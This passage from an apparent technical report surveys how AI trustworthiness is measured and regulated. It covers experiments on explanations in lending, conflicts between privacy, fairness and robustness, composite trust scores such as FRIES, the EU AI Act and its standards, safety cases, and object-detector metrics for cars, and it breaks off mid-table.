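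In credit, the largest experiment is Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. It asked 8,860 adults to judge a simple algorithm's decisions about imaginary loan applicants. A control group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm. Other groups saw which factors it had used and how important they were, with or without further details and the exact rule. The table shows how many people correctly challenged each wrongful refusal:

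| Reason the refusal was wrong | List of data | Factors used | Factors and details | Factors, details and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data about the applicant | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Too much reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| A relevant factor ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

People who saw more of the algorithm's logic were worse at noticing that it was flawed, but more of them felt confident about challenging decisions. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense. The participants were consumers, not lenders. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment shows only that some explanations work worse than others.

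Loan officers may need encouragement to use an explanation, or even look at one. In a field experiment reported in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when urged to question a model's recommendations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants played loan officers, and some explanations revealed that the model penalized women or non-White borrowers. Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment sought the model's predictions but avoided the explanations.

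### Readable models or better testing?

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would amount to the same model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases, and its readers can't tell which. Rudin also argued that readable models often do about as well as black boxes on tables of meaningful data, such as criminal or credit records, despite the common belief that they are less accurate. A short list of rules based on age, sex and past offenses predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial score.

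Rudin's first argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a model. The Shapley values in the lending example are exactly right, but an applicant may take them to mean more than they do. The second argument is harder to answer where it applies, since a lender that can get the same accuracy from a scorecard gains nothing from a black box and has to defend the black box's explanations. This argument is weaker for images, because a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a doctor. Some researchers build networks that compare parts of an image with examples from the training data, so that the comparison is the explanation. Nicolson and colleagues used a network of this kind, and some of the clinicians in their study found its explanations confusing.

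Making a model readable doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice its flaws. The algorithm in Belton and colleagues' experiment was a decision tree, and the people who saw its exact rule were the worst at spotting bad logic. It is plausible that readable models are mainly for auditors, who have more time and training than a consumer in an online survey, but the experiment did not test this.

Other critics would rely on testing. Nicolson and colleagues quote a call for "rigorous internal and external validation" as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Testing is clearly the right way to find out whether a model will perform well at a new hospital, because no explanation measures an error rate.

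The reply is that validation covers only the conditions and groups that somebody thought to test, and that it can't explain why an applicant was refused. For example, external validation can miss a model's reliance on chest drains. A saliency map might lead a developer to suspect this reliance, but the watermark experiment shows why the developer would still have to compare the model's performance on patients with and without drains.

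## Can the properties be achieved together and summed into one score?

An explanation that helps a patient understand a prediction can also help an attacker work out whose records are in the training data. Improving one property often weakens another, though researchers have proved few of these conflicts unavoidable. Several groups have combined the properties into a single trust score. These scores are easy to calculate, but the choice of scales and weights can reverse a ranking.

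### Conflicts between properties

Making a model more robust or more private often makes it less accurate. Training against adversarial examples makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, and differential privacy makes X-ray models worse at ranking patients. Strobel and Shokri examine how privacy conflicts with the other properties.

In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a decision tree on law school admissions data while limiting the gap between two groups' false negative rates. The smaller the allowed gap, the more easily an attacker could tell which qualified members of the disadvantaged group were in the training data. When a group's examples are few or very varied, a model may meet the fairness requirement by memorizing them instead of learning a general pattern. Differential privacy suppresses this memorization, so it lowers accuracy most for small groups.

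A proof also shows that, in some settings, no differentially private method can make group error rates exactly equal. In the simplest case, where the allowance δ is zero, any model that training could produce from one dataset must still be possible after one record changes. Changing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so the same model must be possible from every dataset. A model guaranteed to have equal error rates would therefore need them on every possible dataset, so it would have to make the same decision for every applicant, such as approving everyone. The proof doesn't rule out a private model that is very probably close to fair.

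The evidence that explanations can weaken privacy comes only from experiments. In a membership inference attack on a network trained on Texas hospital records, researchers used only its feature attributions to judge whether a given record was in the training data. Large attributions indicate that a small change to the input would change the output a lot, which suggests that the prediction is uncertain and the record is therefore less likely to have been in the training data. Adversarial training also made membership inference easier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It forces the model to give the same answer everywhere near each training image, so each image has more influence on the model. Strobel and Shokri think better methods might avoid both problems.

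Privacy and resistance to poisoned data (data planted by an attacker in the training set) support each other, because both require that no small group of records has much influence on the model.

### Five properties at once

In 2021, Singh and colleagues made an early attempt to measure several properties together. They trained four types of model on eight datasets, including mortgage applications, medical spending and heart disease. For each model they measured accuracy, the ratio of selection rates between groups, the faithfulness of LIME's explanations, and the average size of the smallest change an attack needed to succeed. They also set aside part of each of seven datasets, such as one region or season, to test the models under changed conditions.

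| Model type | Accuracy | Faithfulness of explanations | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (decision trees built in sequence) | Usually the best | Often in the bottom two | Among the best |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | Good on most datasets | Usually second | Among the best |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs) | Often poor | Usually the best | Relatively poor |
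| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | Usually poor | Usually the worst | Often the worst |

No type of model was best at everything, and none was consistently the fairest. To reduce unfairness, the researchers gave some combinations of group and outcome more weight in training. This narrowed the gaps substantially, but accuracy fell slightly for the tree-based models and often more for the neural network. Resistance to attack usually fell too, sometimes markedly. In the changed conditions, accuracy dropped by 10–15% for some models, and fairness and resistance to attack also worsened considerably. A fairness result from one region therefore needs external validation as much as an accuracy figure does.

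The details of the ranking are less certain. LIME explains a model by fitting a linear one, which may favor logistic regression. The attacks used only 20 records per run. The study's printed formula for balanced accuracy averages two predictive values instead of sensitivity and specificity.

Later work supports the general finding but suggests that the size of a conflict depends on the method. *VTruST* (2024) selects training examples according to their value for accuracy, fairness or robustness. Using 60% of the data, it achieved a better tradeoff between errors and unfairness than the methods it was compared with. Even so, when the importance given to each goal was changed, improving one still made another worse. The X-ray experiments also suggest that the method matters, since a developer who had tried only a network pretrained on ordinary photographs would have greatly overestimated how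 much privacy reduces performance.

### The FRIES Trust Score

Rutinowski and colleagues combine five aspects in the FRIES Trust Score, named after fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. They adapted it from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank the ways a product might fail. In the original method, as Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* explains, engineers rate each failure for likelihood, seriousness and ease of detection, then multiply the three ratings. FRIES reverses the scales so that a high number is good:

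1. For each aspect, choose one to three risks, such as biased decisions or undetected tampering.
2. Rate each risk from 0 to 10 for occurrence (10 means it can't happen), significance (10 means negligible harm) and detection (10 means certain detection).
3. Multiply the three ratings and take the cube root, which returns the result to a scale of 0 to 10.
4. Average the results within each aspect.
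5. Multiply each aspect's score by its weight and add up the five results. The weights sum to 1.

Rutinowski and colleagues give this example:

| Aspect | Weight | Risk | Ratings | Cube root | Aspect score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.2 | Biased requests for input | 4, 4, 8 | 5.04 | 5.04 | 1.01 |
| Robustness | 0.2 | Model inversion attacks | 4, 8, 9 | 6.60 | 5.90 | 1.18 |
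| | | Adversarial attacks | 7, 4, 5 | 5.19 | | |
| Integrity | 0.2 | Closed-source model | 3, 9, 2 | 3.78 | 3.78 | 0.76 |
| Explainability | 0.3 | Users overestimate their understanding | 8, 4, 5 | 5.43 | 5.43 | 1.63 |
| Safety | 0.1 | Outputs expose private data | 6, 3, 6 | 4.76 | 4.76 | 0.48 |

The total is 5.06, or 5.05 without rounding along the way. Taking the cube root keeps scores from crowding at the bottom of the scale. With random ratings, 92% of scores based on the plain product would be 4.5 or lower, compared with 45% of those based on the cube root. But the cube root also lets good ratings offset a terrible one. A risk that is unlikely (9), extremely severe (1) and easy to detect (9) scores 4.33, slightly better than a risk rated 4, 5 and 4.

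A rating of 0 is meant to prevent this. According to the text, a single 0 means nobody should trust the model or dataset as a whole. But the printed algorithm sets that aspect to 0 and then adds up the weighted aspects as usual, so a 0 for safety in the example lowers the total only from 5.05 to 4.57. At these weights, a model with a 0 for safety and perfect scores elsewhere would get 9 out of 10.

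The rule for a rating of 10 fails too. It should raise the whole aspect to 10, so that raters can dismiss a risk that can't occur, but a later line of the algorithm overwrites the result. An impossible risk (10) that would be extremely severe (1) and hard to detect (1) scores 2.15 instead of 10.

### Ten raters and a withdrawn dataset

Rutinowski and colleagues asked ten machine learning researchers and users to score three datasets and three models:

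| Dataset or model | Content or purpose | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LARa | Movements of 16 consenting people doing warehouse work | 6.89 |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities | 5.05 |
| DukeMTMC | Surveillance video of students | 3.12 |
| YOLO | Detecting objects in images | 5.81 |
| GoogleNet | Classifying images | 4.42 |
| GPT-3 | Generating text | 3.19 |

The creators of DukeMTMC used eight cameras to film about 2,000 people at Duke University without their knowledge, and later withdrew the dataset. It got the lowest average score, but the raters disagreed about it more than about anything else, and two of them gave it a 5, which is about the average for CelebA.

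The range shown for the middle of the DukeMTMC scores starts at 0. Under the printed formula, the total is 0 only if all five aspects score 0, although explainability was the highest-rated aspect of every dataset. The raters' software may therefore have applied the veto that the printed algorithm lacks. If so, the two raters who gave a 5 did not consider secret filming an unacceptable risk.

The raters agreed fairly well on some aspects, but their safety ratings for YOLO covered nearly the whole scale. Several found the middle of the scale ambiguous and couldn't tell a significance of 4 from one of 5. Rutinowski and colleagues interpret the overlap between raters as a sign of reliability, but they report no statistic for agreement. Agreement also wouldn't show that the score is valid, which would take evidence that models with higher scores cause less harm. The researchers did not look for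 such evidence in this experiment.

*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) tested another scorecard, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table, and came closer to measuring usefulness. It gave people one of two versions of a report-writing system, designed to score high or low on the table's nine criteria. Users of the high-scoring version found it more credible and less risky. But they did not write significantly better reports or work faster, and on average the other group did slightly better on both.

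### Other ways to combine the numbers

Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, in *A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models*, present a tool from the University of Zurich that replaces most human ratings with calculations. It converts 23 metrics to scores from 1 to 5, averages them within four "pillars" and then averages the pillars. Users can change the conversions and the weights. The researchers compared two models that classify cyberattacks on small computers:

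| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% |
| Fairness | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Explainability | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Robustness | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Accountability | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Trust score | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The researchers recommend the first model despite its lower accuracy. Its accountability score differs from the second model's because of two metrics, which cover rescaling the training data and the share of cases held back for testing. The same developer rescaled the data and held back 20% for the first model, but skipped the rescaling and held back 10% for the second. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of accuracy but doesn't improve the model's behavior. With 888 and 391 test cases, the margins of error are about 2.3 and 3.3 percentage points, so the tests can't establish which model is more accurate. The first model's fairness score is based on underfitting, overfitting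 and the balance of classes in the training data, none of which compares groups of people.

*How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (Wong, Wang and Hryniowski, 2020) avoids weighting different properties by looking only at confidence. Its NetTrustScore scores each correct answer as the model's confidence and each wrong answer as one minus that confidence, then averages the results. It ranked four image networks in the same order as accuracy did. ResNet-50 came first with 0.776, although it was the most confident when it was wrong.

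The NetTrustScore rewards exaggerated confidence. If a model is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence, it scores 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. If it reports 100% confidence instead, it scores 0.75. The measure is therefore not proper, in the sense used for the Brier score. Wong and colleagues allow a heavier penalty for confident mistakes, but reporting 100% confidence still scores higher if, for example, the credit for wrong answers is squared.

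Confiance.ai, a French research program on AI in critical systems, applied multi-criteria decision theory to the problem. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) set out four steps: arrange the properties in a tree, choose a metric for each, convert every metric to a 0-to-1 scale that reflects the preferences of the people concerned, and combine the results. They accept that trustworthiness can't be measured in the strict sense, since there is no reference quantity to compare it with.

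They also explain why a weighted sum is a poor way to combine properties that interact. More accurate models usually do better on damaged images, as *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* points out, so a sum that includes both accuracy and robustness partly counts the same strength twice. They suggest using the Choquet integral instead, which assigns a weight to every set of properties. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for robustness and 0.3 for fairness, and another scores 0.7 for all three. With equal weights, both average 0.7. If accuracy and robustness together have a weight of only 0.5 because they overlap, the first model gets 0.3 for the level it reaches on all three properties, plus 0.6 × 0.5 for the extra level it reaches on those two, for a total of 0.6. The second model still gets 0.7.

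The weights are hard to find. Three properties need six weights, the seven on NIST's list need 126, and each further property roughly doubles the number. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applies the method to rankings of countries, names this growth as a drawback. In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues still described the final step as "work in progress". The program ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*. Two months later, *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining scores for robustness, uncertainty and monitoring with tropical algebra. This is a kind of arithmetic in which taking the larger or smaller of two numbers replaces addition.

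The SAFE metrics for financial models cover sustainability (meaning robustness), accuracy, fairness and explainability. All four come from Lorenz curves, which economists use to describe inequality, so they share a scale from 0 to 1. This is more consistent than converting unrelated metrics one by one. But a shared scale doesn't make a gain of 0.1 in fairness worth the same as a gain of 0.1 in accuracy.

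### How scales and weights decide the winner

Equal weights may look neutral, but the conversion to a common scale can still determine the result. Suppose a hospital compares two models, one with an AUROC of 0.90 and a privacy budget (ε) of 8, the other with an AUROC of 0.85 and an ε of 1. It converts AUROC so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, which gives the models 0.8 and 0.7. For privacy, an ε of 0 earns 1 point, and the score falls in a straight line to 0 at a chosen maximum:

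| Maximum ε on the scale | First model's average | Second model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.50 | (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.80 |
| 100 | (0.8 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.86 | (0.7 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.845 |

The hospital's choice of maximum decides which model wins, even though both properties always have the same weight.

With equal weights, a property's share of the total also depends on how many parts the list is divided into. Robustness is one of four pillars in the Zurich tool and one of five aspects in FRIES. In *FederatedTrust* (2023), a score for models that several organizations train without pooling their data, it is one of six. Robustness would therefore count for 25%, 20% or 17% of the total.

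A developer who knows the formula can also raise the score without improving the model. In the FRIES example, adding a second integrity risk rated 9, 9 and 9 would raise the integrity score from 3.78 to 6.39 and the total from 5.05 to 5.57. The Zurich tool makes this harder by calculating most of its metrics, but a developer could still gain points by completing a form or changing the size of the test set.

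The best argument for a single score is that buyers have to compare unlike properties anyway. A hospital that chooses between two models has in effect decided how much accuracy it will give up for privacy, and explicit weights let other people dispute that decision. Net benefit already combines missed illnesses and false alarms in one number, but it weights them according to a particular decision, such as how many needless biopsies a doctor would accept to find one cancer. A general trust score has no such decision to base its weights on. Weights set for one use are easier to defend, especially if the evaluator varies them over a reasonable range and reports whether the ranking changes.

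### Minimums and profiles

Reporting the lowest score instead of the average keeps strengths from hiding a fatal weakness. Stacklok's *Scores and alternatives* does this for the safety of software packages, and compares an average to saying a house's doors are mostly closed when one is open. In the FRIES example, the lowest score would be 3.78, for integrity. The properties must still share a common scale to determine which is lowest, and improving any other property doesn't raise the reported score.

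Setting a separate minimum for each property avoids the need for a common scale. A hospital could require a sensitivity of at least 85% in every group and an ε of at most 1, each in its own units. A requirement that people consent to being filmed would have excluded DukeMTMC regardless of its other scores. *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, 2023) builds on a catalog from the German research organization Fraunhofer that works this way. An assessor estimates the risk for each property, drops the properties where the risk is low, and sets objectives for the rest. The assessor then checks each property separately, looks for conflicts between them, and judges whether the overall risk has fallen far enough.

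The result is a profile with one entry per property, which is sometimes enough to choose a model. In the Zurich comparison, the first model did at least as well as the second on all four pillars, so no set of pillar weights could have put the second ahead. When each model is better at something, the buyer has to decide which properties matter more, and using a total score would only move that decision into the choice of weights.

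A set of minimums can also be impossible to meet because the properties conflict. In the X-ray comparison, no model trained with an ε of at most 1 had an AUROC above 0.821. A hospital that required both that level of privacy and an AUROC of 0.85 would have had to relax one requirement or wait for a better training method.

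## Do laws and standards set pass marks?

Laws set few numerical minimums for properties such as accuracy and robustness. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies across industries and requires these and other properties of high-risk systems, but gives no numerical limit for any of them. International standards for machine learning mostly describe how to measure a property, not how good the result has to be. Older safety standards do contain limits, but these apply to a whole safety function, such as automatic braking. A machine learning model could not meet the strictest of these limits by itself.

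### What the AI Act requires

High-risk systems include stand-alone ones for sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and AI on which the safety of certain regulated products depends. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. These are the main ones for measurement:

| Article | What the provider has to do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
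| 9, risk management | Test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Which metrics, which pass marks and how much risk |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and correct harmful biases | How large a gap between groups is too large |
| 13, transparency | Tell users how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups | Which groups to report |
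| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | How many of its mistakes they have to catch |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an "appropriate" level of all three throughout the system's life | What level is appropriate |

The provider gets the first say on what "appropriate" means because it sets the pass marks for its own tests. Article 9 at least prevents it from setting them after seeing the results. A credit scoring provider also checks its own compliance with the Act. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can currently need an outside assessor.

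The EU AI Act defines neither "accuracy" nor "robustness". *Article 15*, a European Commission guide to that article, lists errors and faults separately from cybersecurity threats such as adversarial examples and poisoned data. A buyer told that a system is robust in the Act's sense therefore still has to check how it withstands attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the rules on both.

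Article 15 also requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. This helps only if the metrics suit the decision. In the clinic where 1% of people are ill, the provider of a rule that flags nobody could truthfully declare 99% accuracy. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but does not require it to set limits.

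### Different routes for loans, medicine and cars

None of these requirements applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, because the technical standards and the national authorities that providers need were late. The Act reaches the three industries in different ways:

| | Credit scoring | Medical devices | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the Act applies | Directly | Directly, alongside EU device law | Mainly through vehicle approval law |
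| Start date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | When the EU adds matching requirements to its vehicle rules |
| Who assesses the system | The provider | Usually an independent body, as part of its assessment of the device | The authority that approves the vehicle |

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI medical device counts as high-risk only if device law already requires an independent assessment. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, this requirement covers roughly Class IIa and above, on a scale from I to III, and most laboratory tests. To avoid duplication, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements it can limit because product law protects people at least as well.

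For vehicles, EU law relies on type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to vehicles. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components. Under the amendment, vehicle law is expected to include matching requirements "in due course", but there is no deadline.

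A system already on the market on its start date is exempt until the provider significantly changes its design. A private lender could therefore adopt a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without the model having to meet Article 15.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

EU data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use restricted data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organizations that use such systems, and to the providers and users of other AI. A bank that buys a credit model can now use restricted data about its own customers to check the model for bias.

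The bank has to show that the check is strictly necessary and that no other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would work. Guesses based on names or addresses probably wouldn't, since they tend to understate gaps. The bank also has to restrict access to the data, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. It can't share the data with other parties, which could make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the check. Article 4a also permits, but does not require, a bank that only uses the model to run the check.

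### The missing standards

The Act was designed to rely on harmonised standards for the detail, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's official journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight and data quality among the subjects for which it requested standards.

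Progress has been slow. The first major standard, EN 18286 on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organizes its work, not how well its model performs. Drafts on risk management and logging, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. So did a cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), which is planned for publication in January 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the major standards published so far, and none is on accuracy or robustness.

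The standards bodies have relaxed their procedure to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if national members approve a draft at the comment stage, the bodies can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. Providers would get guidance sooner, but the first edition might contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

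The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published documents on measurement, including ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), which covers classifiers. It defines accuracy, sensitivity, F1, AUROC and related measures, and describes how to compare models fairly, for example by keeping test data separate from training data and checking whether a difference could be due to chance. Two laboratories that follow it should get comparable results, but it sets no minimum score.

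The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and its second part describes how to use formal ones. With a formal method, an engineer might choose a range of inputs, such as every version of an image up to 10% brighter or darker, and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same throughout. The engineer still has to decide whether 10% is enough for the particular road or clinic.

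ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes common sources of bias and ways to measure it, including comparisons of selection rates and error rates. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) describes ways to reduce it. Some fairness measures conflict, so a lender that follows both documents still has to choose between them.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers have long had to justify systems that no single score could describe. In many industries they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It contains the company's claim, evidence such as test results and other records, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. The National Academies committee cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of the method.

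Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a university campus, in daylight and at no more than 20 km/h. It claims that the risk to pedestrians is below an agreed limit, and divides this into smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The camera system detects pedestrians in time to stop | Detection rates for each scenario, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van |
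| If the camera misses someone, a laser sensor triggers the brakes | Track tests with the camera switched off |
| The shuttle stops if fog or darkness takes it outside its permitted conditions | Recorded trips in fog and at dusk |

Writing out the argument lets a reviewer look for gaps in it. For example, the second claim is weak if fog blinds the camera and the laser sensor at the same time, and a track test in clear weather can't reveal this. A company that wants approval will look for evidence in its favor, so the committee recommends that a separate team design the tests and collect the test data.

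A safety case also needs a limit on risk, and engineers can't find that limit by measuring the system. The National Academies committee calls it tolerable risk and says setting it requires dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. The limit depends on the use. People accept more risk in a military aircraft than in the same aircraft carrying paying passengers, and the Wright brothers accepted even more risk.

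Some standards set numerical limits for tolerable risk. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For functions in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest fewer than one per 100 million hours. The standard's committee suggests that traffic lights might need the lowest level and an aircraft's electronic flight controls the highest.

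### From 97% to one in a billion

The committee's report, which describes the field as of the end of 2024, says machine learning falls far short of such limits. It compares 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet with an error rate of one in a billion, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The committee believes existing machine learning methods can't close this gap alone.

The comparison is rough. The 97.0% is the share of photographs for which a 2019 model had the right label among its five best guesses. Its first guess was right for 84.3%, and the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reached 91.0%. Safety engineers usually count dangerous failures per hour, not wrong labels per photograph. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because some wrong labels, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another, are harmless, and a car photographs the same pedestrian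 many times.

A calculation gives the committee's point stronger support. To show with 95% confidence that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours, a company would need about three billion hours of testing without one, or more than 340,000 years of continuous driving by a single vehicle. No test set or trial can provide that before a product's release, so most of the evidence has to come from the design of the whole system.

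Engineers can combine sensors, for instance. If six detectors each miss 3% of obstacles and their failures are independent, all six miss the same obstacle less than once in a billion times. But if all six fail together in one situation in 100,000, such as thick smoke, the combined failure rate is at least 10,000 times the target. Any safety case that relies on backup sensors needs evidence about how often they fail together.

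The committee traces much of the problem to differences between machine learning researchers and safety engineers. In Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Safety engineers also limit where a system operates so that they can make it safe there, while researchers try to build models that work everywhere. Safety engineers expect a written specification for each part, but a learned model's specification is in effect its training data.

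To bring the two together, the committee proposes dividing the conditions of use into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each. Suppose a detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians in daylight and 90% on rainy nights, and that 5% of its encounters are on rainy nights and the rest in daylight. Its average is 99.4%, which would pass a general requirement of 99%. But 84% of the pedestrians it misses are on rainy nights, and it would fail if each scenario required 99%.

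Scenarios can't include situations nobody has thought of. The committee wants systems to recognize unfamiliar objects and respond cautiously, but it concedes that engineers can't check before release whether their test objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the systems will meet. It therefore also asks for independent investigation of accidents and near misses, and for upgrades that remove their causes. ISO and IEC have begun to address learned models in safety functions. They published a technical report (TR 5469) in 2024 and are drafting a specification (TS 22440) that is due to add requirements.

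### Should a law contain the numbers?

The main objection to the AI Act's approach is that a provider can choose an easy pass mark. A regulator who disagrees then has to argue about what "appropriate" means for each system, against a company that knows the system much better. A fixed number would be easier to enforce and would let buyers compare products. It would also make the permitted level of harm public, so people who never chose the model could object to that level.

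But with one pass mark for every use, the wrong model would often pass. If the law required 95% accuracy, the clinic's rule that flags nobody would pass, and the model that finds most of the illnesses would fail. A minimum sensitivity would not solve this, since a model that flags everyone would pass. Adding a minimum specificity would not be enough either, because a model's usefulness also depends on prevalence and on the harm of a false alarm.

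A relative pass mark avoids some of these problems. A regulator could require a model to have a higher net benefit than flagging everyone or flagging nobody, at every decision threshold that a reasonable doctor might use. The same requirement would work for many diseases, and a model that flags nobody would fail it. But it is a low standard, and it doesn't cover fairness or resistance to attack.

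Fixed pass marks make most sense where a regulator can also fix the task and the test. The National Academies committee points to UN Regulation 157, which requires automated lane-keeping systems to pass a standard set of driving scenarios before approval. Every manufacturer faces the same scenarios, so a pass means much the same for all of them. Lenders have different applicants and hospitals have different patients, so the same score can mean different things from one lender or hospital to the next. In lending and healthcare, a variable pass mark is more reasonable, provided that the provider sets it before testing, justifies it by the harm of each kind of error, and reports results for each group and condition.

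Fixed tests also have a drawback, since manufacturers can design a system to pass the known scenarios. The committee suggests that independent experts regularly change and randomize the scenarios, using recent failures as a guide. That would be easier if the numbers and scenarios were in technical standards, which are generally quicker to revise than laws. Standards can be slow too, though, as the wait for the AI Act's standards shows.

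## How are models assessed in cars?

Assessors test a car's perception model by itself, then the whole vehicle in simulators and on test tracks, and later compare its crash record with that of human drivers. They need all three because a model's error rate does not determine how often the car crashes. Suppose a camera system analyzes 10 frames a second and gets 99.9% of them right. It then gets 36 of the 36,000 frames in an hour wrong. Software that tracks objects between frames can usually fill the gaps if the errors are scattered. But if all 36 come in a row, the car can fail to detect a pedestrian for 3.6 seconds, in which it travels 50 meters at 50 km/h. Errors often come in runs because neighboring frames look almost the same.

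### Scoring a detector

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. To decide whether a box is in the right place, evaluators divide the area it shares with a hand-drawn box by the total area the two boxes cover. This ratio is called the intersection over union (IoU). If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and equally tall, but one is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 columns of pixels and cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as correct if the minimum IoU is set at 0.5, but not at 0.75.

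The usual summary is average precision, an estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose some images contain four pedestrians, and the detector draws five boxes. In order of confidence, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The evaluator goes down the list and notes the precision at each correct box, which is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The fourth pedestrian, whom the detector never found, counts as zero:

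average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all classes of object, such as pedestrians, cyclists and signs.

Like AUROC, average precision covers every threshold, although the car will use only one or a few. It also gives every object the same weight, so missing a pedestrian five meters in front of the car lowers the score no more than missing one behind a fence on the far side of the road.

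An evaluator can report results separately for each range of distances, or give more weight to objects the car might soon hit. Suppose there are ten pedestrians, and the one in the car's path has a weight of 5 while the others each have a weight of 1. A detector that misses one pedestrian finds 90% of them, but its weighted score is 9/14 (64%) if it misses the one in the car's path and 13/14 (93%) if it misses any other. The weights reflect a judgment about harm, much like the exchange rate in net benefit.

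Another option is to run the car's planning software twice, once with the detector's output and once with the objects' true positions, and measure how much the planned braking and steering differ. Detection mistakes that don't change the plan don't affect the score. The drawback is that the score also depends on the planner, so a new planner can change it.

### Three standards for three kinds of failure

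Carmakers use different standards for different causes of failure. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. Most of a perception model's mistakes fall under ISO 21448, because they happen without any fault in the car.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) applies both ideas to AI in cars and concentrates on machine learning. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. ISO already lists it as due for revision but gives no date for a new edition.

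### From a missed stop sign to a set of images

BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, starts from one hazard and derives requirements for a detector and its data:

| Step | Result in the example |
|---|---|
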